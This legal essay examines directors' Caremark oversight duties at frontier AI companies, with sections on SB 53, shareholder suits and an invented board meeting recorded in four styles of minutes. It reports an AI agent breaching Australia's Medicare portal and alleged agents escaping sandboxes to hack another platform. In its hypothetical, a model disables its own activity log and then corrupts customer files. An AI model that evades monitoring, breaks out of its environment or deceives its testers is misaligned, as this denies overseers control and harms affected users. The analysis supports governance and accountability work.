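No court has decided whether preventing serious harm from an AI model is mission critical, as food safety was at Blue Bell. The argument that it is would be easiest to make for Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on AI models almost as completely as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. Anthropic has also written responsible development into its charter. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement of "existential risks to humanity" from advanced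 AI. A director would have trouble calling those risks a side issue, although Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could argue that they sell many things besides AI. AmerisourceBergen's directors made a similar argument about syringes and lost, because the law at issue governed the company's central business. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that a diversified company may be more exposed if one AI system supports all its products, because a single failure would spread to all of them. This is a sensible account of the risk, but a judge would still ask which law the company was likely to break.

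That essay mainly concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems change how later versions of themselves are built. It argues that boards using such systems already risk liability under *Caremark*. Their engineers may have gone without secure logs or human approval to save money, and the essay treats this as a deliberate choice, which would bring it closer to bad faith. The engineers' choice is weak evidence against the directors, because managers who cut monitoring costs may be making a poor business decision and the directors may know nothing of it. The essay concedes much of this, saying that the case becomes strong only if someone warned the directors and they went ahead without adequate reports.

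Other writers also think the duty already applies:

- Meson, a corporate lawyer writing on The D&O Diary, calls any decision to deploy or build AI "a Caremark event." He has in mind mostly companies that buy AI or build on someone else's model, and says the board's duty depends on how central the system is to the business.
- Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* thinks courts may treat AI risks as mission critical, particularly where AI is the essence of the company's business.
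- Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, is more cautious in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He agrees that AI can become mission critical but insists that the standard remains bad faith. Directors, he writes, do not have to understand how a model works or guarantee that it performs well.

All three also cite a 2023 McDonald's case, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers have oversight duties within their own areas. A chief technology officer or head of safety could therefore be a defendant. Such a claim could still fail, as the claims against Boeing's officers did, if the board was fit to decide whether to pursue it.

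### What SB 53 adds

The strongest reason to doubt that *Marchand* fits AI companies is that they have no equivalent of the FDA or FAA. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed federal rules, and their regulators inspected them. Meson notes that no federal statute sets out how a company must govern AI. He expects courts to judge whether conduct was reasonable by a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But a *Caremark* claim requires more than carelessness, which is all that unreasonable conduct shows.

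California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly fills the gap. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As Stanford Law School explains, covered developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their controls. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using models internally.

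The statute's most important provision for directors requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. This makes a company's safety promises legally binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to run a certain test before each release, and managers told the board they were skipping it, the directors would have been warned that the company was breaking the law, which is much better evidence for a plaintiff than a warning of risk.

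SB 53 is still a weak basis for a large lawsuit. A company that writes a vague framework has few specific obligations. The fines are tiny for companies this large, and a capable model trained with less computation can fall outside the law. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The European Union's AI Act is broader, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

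### Business risk and harm to outsiders

A shareholder who could not identify a broken law would have to base a claim on business risk, as SolarWinds' shareholders did. In 2020 attackers corrupted the company's software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for online service providers but dismissed the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed because the shareholders had not pleaded specific facts showing bad faith.

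The judge in *Bingle* thought directors might be liable for ignoring a business risk only in "an extreme hypothetical." The Safra Center for Ethics suggests that AI could produce such a case. This is plausible for a disaster that employees had clearly warned the board about, but not for most problems with AI models. The Center also lists features that might make a business risk mission critical, such as heavy reliance on one component and the existence of industry standards. It cites *Bingle* for this list, but the shareholders lost that case.

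Based on the SolarWinds case, Stanford Law School advises a company's top lawyer to present AI safety to the board as a legal and safety obligation, not as a question of efficiency. Directors would then find it harder to neglect the subject, or to plead ignorance if they did.

A derivative suit also requires a loss to the company, which Boeing's shareholders could easily show. An AI model could injure many people but cost its developer very little, for instance if victims could not trace the harm to the model or the law did not make the developer pay. The claim would then be worth almost nothing, however badly the board had behaved. At a public benefit corporation, a shareholder with a large enough stake could argue instead that directors had failed to weigh the interests of the people harmed, but that suit would also be difficult because courts defer to directors on how they balance those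 interests.

People outside the company need a different kind of lawsuit. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems. The groups are suing on their own behalf under California's unfair competition law, so they do not have to own shares or show that a director acted in bad faith.

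The advocacy groups' suit could still help a shareholder later. As in *Chou*, directors who sign a filing that describes the suit could hardly deny having heard of the alleged incidents. But the complaint contains untested allegations from the companies' opponents, and a court would want a more specific warning before finding a red flag.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." The breach is a useful test of what an investor would need to find in the board's records before bringing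 a Caremark claim, though it does not show that any OpenAI director was at fault.

| Records | Prong | What would support a claim | What would help the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee charters and meeting calendars | One | Nobody on the board had responsibility for what agents do outside OpenAI's systems | A committee had that responsibility and met regularly before June |
| Rules for reporting incidents | One | Managers could decide for themselves whether to tell directors | A written rule set out what must reach the board, and how soon |
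| Minutes and slides from before June | One | No regular discussion of agents gaining unauthorized access | Regular reports on the subject, with directors' questions |
| Reports of similar earlier incidents | Two | Directors learned of them and did nothing | Directors learned of them and followed up on a remedy |
| Minutes and messages from June to September | Two | Directors knew of the breach and did not ask about fixing the cause or telling Australia | Directors pressed for both, or had not yet heard of the breach |

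A prong-one claim looks difficult because OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. An investor might object that the committee belongs to the Foundation and is not a reporting system for OpenAI Group's board. That technical argument would probably fail if OpenAI Group's directors saw the committee's reports. The Foundation and OpenAI Group boards had nearly the same members after the 2025 restructuring.

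Prong two would depend mostly on when directors learned of the Medicare breach. The breach might have been a warning, but only about later incidents, as the Lion Air crash was for Boeing. The advocacy groups allege in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that in July hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their protected environments and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. An investor would need a document from between the breach and the July incident showing that directors knew about the breach. If managers had not discovered the breach by then, no such document would exist.

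Matera points out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that even if no warning about a particular incident reaches directors, they may receive another kind of evidence, such as signs that the monitoring itself is failing. A report to the board that OpenAI often discovered its agents' intrusions late would be one such sign, even if it did not mention Medicare. Under the 2025 inspection rules, an investor would be much more likely to get that report than engineers' messages about the delays.

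The investor would then need to show a legal violation and a loss to OpenAI. SB 53 probably would not provide the violation, because its definition of a critical safety incident generally requires physical injury, catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Laws against unauthorized computer access fit better, but many require intent, and it is unsettled whose intent counts when an agent acts on its own. A breach with minor effects might cost OpenAI little unless it led to fines, canceled contracts or costly new rules.

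### Suits so far

No shareholder appears to have publicly brought a Caremark suit against a frontier AI company's directors over model safety, or sued to enforce a Section 220 demand on the subject. Shareholders may have sent demands that remain private, since a demand is a letter to the company and usually becomes public only if the company resists and the shareholder sues.

Shareholders have sued AI companies' directors over other legal risks. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen brought a derivative suit in federal court in California against thirteen Alphabet directors and executives. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Rosen accuses them of letting Google train AI on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices. He also says Alphabet overpaid for $169.6 billion of its own shares because investors did not know about the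 legal risk. He wants damages, the return of executives' pay and changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. The allegations are untested, and Alphabet had not responded by late November.

Two months earlier, an Oklahoma police pension fund had sued Alphabet's directors over a long series of privacy violations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). Apple's directors face a suit much like Rosen's, described in Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. This kind of claim currently works better for copyright and privacy than for model safety, because the laws are well established and shareholders can use other people's lawsuits and government penalties to show that directors were warned and to measure the loss.

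The closest case about the safety of a technology product concerns the gaming platform Roblox. Shareholders have sued its directors and executives in Delaware, accusing them of failing to protect children who use the platform and of insider trading. Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit* reports that the defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the board consistently monitored safety risks. If the court reaches that argument, it will have to decide how much monitoring is enough when the danger comes from software and the people using it.

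## Real oversight or sanitized minutes at frontier AI companies

There has been no court case on model safety, so any account of how the threat of a lawsuit would affect a frontier AI board is partly a prediction. Directors might learn more about their models, write less down, or ignore the threat.

### How the threat might work

The first argument for the optimistic prediction is that the evidence that defeats a prong one claim, such as a safety committee's charter, calendar and reporting rules, is hard to produce without also having the committee, the meetings and the reports. Shapira (2025) explains in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that directors otherwise have a strong incentive to stay ignorant, because it is hard to blame them for lawbreaking they did not know about. Prong one removes much of that incentive, because a court can hold ignorance of a critical risk against them. Shapira expects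 more bad news to be reported up the company as a result, early enough for managers to fix the problem.

Good minutes may also improve the next decision. Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion and now works with a law firm that advises boards, makes this case in his lecture *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* (2024). He recommends that directors approve each set of minutes at the next meeting, when they can still remember what they asked and can see which questions managers never answered. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible AI developers.

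That is probably right for a developer whose documents show careful work, but one that skipped a test has much less reason to keep documents that would show it. Shapira's mechanism also relied partly on shareholders' access to internal messages, which SB 21 has since narrowed.

The pessimistic prediction, that boards will sanitize their records, rests on the bad faith standard. Shareholders must prove that directors knew they were failing in their duty, and a written warning is the easiest proof. AI companies may produce an unusual number of warnings, because their staff disagree about how dangerous the models are and how to measure the danger. A researcher might write that a model could be deceiving its testers, without being sure or having any way to find out before release. If the model later caused harm, that speculative memo would look like a precise warning. Directors who remembered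 what happened to the Collins email at Boeing might prefer to hear such doubts by telephone, so that there is no written record.

Ordinary legal advice could add to the pressure to sanitize board records. Bafus, Bell and Grasso, in *AI in the Boardroom*, suggest that boards set rules on which AI tools directors may use and how long those tools keep information, partly because it could come out in a lawsuit. Such rules are sensible for confidential data, but a board that quickly deletes AI-generated meeting notes also loses a record that might have contradicted its official minutes.

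Sanitizing minutes gives directors only limited protection. Shapira quotes a Delaware judge who wrote in a 2023 case about Walmart and opioids that "sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions." Judges therefore infer what directors were thinking from the circumstances. The Walmart case also showed that heavily redacting board papers can backfire, because a court may take the redactions as a sign that directors never dealt with the subject.

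Both predictions assume that directors take the threat of liability seriously, but directors have some reason not to. Few Caremark claims succeed, insurers paid the settlements at Boeing and Meta, and founders, a trust or a nonprofit control most frontier AI boards. The sums are also small for this industry, since Boeing's $237.5 million settlement would be about 0.014 percent of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Lawsuits are also slow. The Blue Bell trial began almost eleven years after the ice cream recall, and an AI company would replace its models many times in that period.

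This argument is convincing about release decisions, because delaying a major model could cost a company far more than any Caremark settlement has. It is less convincing about paperwork. Better minutes take only a few hours of a lawyer's time, so a board may keep them even if the threat of liability is weak.

That difference in cost makes a fourth outcome likely, in which a board keeps long, tidy records of its safety process that show little sign anyone exercised judgment. This can happen without any plan to mislead. Strine describes companies that draft parts of their minutes before the meeting, so that a tax matter that took the board five minutes fills two and a half pages while an hour-long debate gets a short paragraph. Shapira calls programs that seem sound from outside but do little to curb wrongdoing "cosmetic compliance", and he regards prong two as the legal remedy for them. The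 remedy is imperfect because a shareholder must first find a clear warning in the polished record.

The optimistic prediction seems the most plausible of these for a board that gets no regular safety reports, because the law requires something the board lacks. Several frontier AI companies already have a committee whose duties include safety. At those companies, the threat of liability is more likely to produce longer records than different decisions.

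### One meeting, four minutes

In this invented example, a listed Delaware company is about to release a new AI model. In 3 of 40 test runs, the model switched off the log of its own actions. Under the company's published safety framework, this is a failed test, and the company may not release the model until it adds a safeguard.

At a board meeting on May 12, the safety lead presents slides on the failure. Managers propose a second log, on separate machines that the model cannot reach. The safety lead expects it to work but wants two weeks to test it. After forty minutes of questions, the seven directors vote six to one to release the model once the second log is running. The dissenting director wants to wait for the test.

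In August the model switches off its log while working for a customer and corrupts the customer's files. The second log does not record this because an engineer misconfigured it. The company loses $300 million in refunds and penalties, and a shareholder makes a Section 220 demand. The four versions of the minute below all record the same meeting.

- **None.** The secretary writes nothing.
- **Bare.** "The board discussed the upcoming release, including safety. The board approved the release."
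- **Full.** "The safety lead reported that the model had switched off its activity log in 3 of 40 test runs, a failure under the company's framework. Managers proposed a second log beyond the model's reach. The safety lead expected it to work but asked for two weeks to test it. Directors asked how soon staff would notice a failure and whether the company could withdraw the model. Managers said they could do both within an hour. For that reason the board approved the release, six votes to one, provided that the second log was running first. The dissenting director would have waited for the test. The safety lead will report on the second log by June 11."
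- **Padded.** "The board received a 64-page presentation on the company's safety program, its eleven categories of evaluation and recent industry developments. The safety lead reviewed results, including opportunities for continued improvement. Directors asked questions and engaged in a robust discussion of all relevant factors. After careful deliberation, the board determined that the release was consistent with the company's commitment to responsible development and approved it."

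| Minute | Prong one | Prong two | Section 220 demand | What an outside safety reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Damaging if the board often does this, though one gap would not prove it had no reporting system | No proof in the minutes that directors heard the warning, and no record of their answer | The shareholder can seek substitutes, such as notes of the meeting | Only that the board keeps poor records |
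| Bare | Some help, if safety comes up at every meeting | Hides the warning and the answer | The company can say that no minutes are missing | That the board approved the release |
| Full | Strong evidence of a working system | Proves that directors knew, and records what they did about it | The shareholder has little need for emails | What failed, why the board went ahead, and what to check next |
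| Padded | Strong evidence on paper | Leaves it unclear whether directors understood the failure | Plenty of paper, and few obvious gaps to justify asking for more | How the process works, but not that a test failed or a director objected |

Shareholders could probably get the safety lead's slides whichever version of the minutes the secretary wrote. The Delaware Code lets them inspect papers connected with a board action, and this board voted on the release. Leaving the failed test out of the minutes would therefore hide how the directors responded, but the slides would still contain the warning. In the padded version, the failure might be one line on page 41 of the presentation, and a judge would have to decide, as in *Clovis*, whether the directors had understood it.

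Shareholders would have a harder time getting records if managers, rather than the board, decided whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision, then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board also received reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. A company with such a policy could argue that shareholders had no right to inspect these reports because they were not connected with any board action. Requiring a board vote on major releases would make warnings easier to find later, which is a good reason to require one, though a cautious lawyer might advise against it for the same reason.

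Writing no minute is probably the worst choice for the directors. They could testify that they discussed the failed test at length, but they would have to explain why nobody wrote it down. Writing the minute after the accident would not be safe either. Strine cites a takeover case in which a board committee approved the minutes of ten meetings after shareholders had sued, and the judge called this "not confidence-inspiring." The bare minute is only slightly better than none, because judges can hold missing topics against directors, a point Sidley's *Best Practices for Minute-Taking* makes about *Hughes*.

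Detailed minutes give a company its best argument against a wider inspection. Even under the older, looser inspection rules, a magistrate refused in 2023 to let shareholders of the software company Zendesk see emails and texts, because informative minutes and presentations already covered what the board had considered.

An outside safety reviewer would want more than minutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify AI companies' safety claims. It lists board minutes, approval emails, messages that escalate a problem, decision logs, and interviews with directors and staff as possible sources. The full minute would show a reviewer where to start, because it mentions a second log, a condition and a report due on June 11. A reviewer with only the padded minute would not know the second log existed.

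### Why the two prongs pull apart

The full minute is also the best evidence for a prong two claim because it proves that the directors knew of a failed test three months before the accident. A shareholder with only the padded minute would have to argue about what the directors understood. Regular reports help defeat a prong one claim, but any of them may contain the warning a shareholder needs for a prong two claim. As the Safra Center for Ethics notes, a board can satisfy one prong without satisfying the other.

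A recorded warning hurts directors mainly when the board has no recorded response to it. In her 2026 opinion for the Delaware Court of Chancery, Zurn wrote that the law presumes directors respond to reports of serious risks in good faith. She also quoted an earlier case on the "vast difference" between a flawed effort and a conscious disregard of duty. The directors in the example asked about detection, set a condition and gave a reason. The failure of their safeguard would not usually amount to bad faith.

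The dissent helps the shareholder a little, because it proves that waiting was an option. But it also shows that the directors argued about the right question, and it might make the suit harder to bring. The shareholder must show that four of the seven directors could not fairly consider suing, and the dissenter faces little risk of liability, so the dissenter probably won't be one of them.

The safest record therefore contains both a warning and a reasoned response to it. Morrison Foerster's *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement* recommends the same for AI problems.

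This protection lasts only if the board follows up. If June 11 passed without a report and nobody asked for one, the same minute would prove that the directors knew the safeguard was untested and did not pursue the matter. Their position would be worse if they knew that managers had released the model before the second log was running. Such a release would violate the company's published framework and probably SB 53, so the directors would have tolerated a legal violation as well as a risk.

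Directors have the most reason to avoid candid minutes when they handled a warning badly. Suppose they heard the warning, asked nothing and approved the release because a competitor was about to launch. An honest minute would be close to an admission of failed oversight. The padded minute would protect them better in court, and an oral warning with no slides would protect them better still. The law therefore encourages candid minutes mainly at boards that already do their job, although reviewers need them most where oversight is poor.

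### What differs from aircraft

Federal rules set out what an airworthy airplane must have, and an inspector can find a missing bolt, but AI developers have no agreed measure of a safe model. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the law firm Akin, contrasts AI with financial reporting, where listed companies must have independent audit committees with charters. It concludes that directors have no similar baseline for AI, so they can't be sure they have done enough. The paper is mainly about companies that use AI, but its point seems at least as true of companies that build it.

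This uncertainty makes it harder both for directors to prove they did enough and for shareholders to prove that a warning was clear. A manager could tell the board in good faith that the logging test was unrealistic, and the directors would have no accepted standard for judging that claim. Judges would probably treat most failed model tests as business risks unless a law or a published framework covers them.

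AI models also change much faster than airplanes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and people use it differently. The model described in the May 12 minute might no longer exist by June, and even Boeing's busy safety committee met only about once every six weeks.

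One proposal is that audit findings expire once the assumptions behind them stop being true. A board could likewise approve one version of a model and require managers to return for new approval after a major change. Directors might then face so many requests that they approve them by habit. Boeing's arrangement for urgent news would be easier to copy. According to Zurn's 2026 opinion, the company aimed to tell the board or its safety committee about significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

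Directors of AI companies also rely heavily on their company's own tests. Boeing's directors had a similar problem, but the FAA could inspect the factory and ground the fleet. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information, and that developers who allow deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The managers who want to release a model may therefore control most of what the directors learn about it.

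Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on competent experts. Matera argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this protection does not cover blind reliance, and that directors should periodically ask whether their reliance still makes sense. He is writing about companies that use AI to monitor compliance, but one of his examples fits AI developers well. A falling number of alerts can be as worrying as a sudden rise, because the monitor may have stopped detecting problems. In the invented case, the second log was not working in June and July, and directors who saw no alerts from it might have felt reassured.

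### Possible remedies

A company could require its minutes to record every vote against a release on safety grounds and the director's reason. In the example, a reviewer would then know that one director thought the safeguard needed testing. Delaware law already gives directors a reason to record their dissent in one narrow situation. Under Section 174 of the corporation statute, a director who opposed an unlawful dividend can escape liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes.

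The main objection is Strine's. He thinks it unwise to attribute views to particular directors, because naming some implies that the others took no part. Directors might also press a colleague to drop an objection before the vote, or object routinely to protect themselves. Recording the vote and the reason without a name would partly address Strine's concern, and he himself criticizes minutes that omit whether a decision was unanimous. The rule should also cover objections from the safety lead, who probably knows more about the model than any director.

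Legislators could protect good-faith deliberation, for example by stopping courts from treating a director's proposal for improvement as evidence of earlier bad faith. That rule would have covered the Collins email. Accident law has a similar rule that generally prevents plaintiffs from using later safety repairs to prove fault. Shapira counts discouraging remedial measures among the main disadvantages of modern oversight suits. But directors are already presumed to act in good faith, and a broad protection would also hide the evidence in the worst cases, such as a director's message admitting that the board knew of a danger and chose to do nothing.

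A narrower protection could be modeled on the safe harbors that Brundage and colleagues discuss. These reduce penalties for organizations that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some bad-faith cases. To earn protection, a board would have to deal with a warning, not just discuss it candidly.

Neither of these changes would uncover a warning that never reached the board. To find one, someone has to compare the minutes with the safety team's original reports, which would also make sanitized minutes fairly easy to spot. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors can examine a developer's governance as well as its models, and continue as the systems change. An auditor could take every failed test from one quarter, trace it through the company's messages, and list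 the failures that the board papers omitted or softened.

The main objection to this remedy is that the auditor's list would itself create legal risk. A list showing directors that managers had softened six warnings would be a clear red flag, so a company afraid of lawsuits might decide not to ask for one. Employees might also write fewer frank reports, depriving engineers of information they need to fix the problem. Internal auditors work for the company, and outside auditors may depend on it for fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and finding other ways to pay for audits. They still worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise." Even so, this remedy is probably the most useful, because a company could not satisfy it just by writing better minutes.

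Directors can also look for themselves, because the Delaware Code gives each of them a right to examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the job. A company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper, and the 2025 limits on what shareholders can obtain do not apply to directors. The dissenting director in the example could have asked for the results of all 40 test runs and the engineers' messages about the second log. Using this right takes technical knowledge and a willingness to annoy colleagues, perhaps including whoever controls the director's seat. A director who found something alarming would also have to act on it, because claiming ignorance in court would then be much harder.
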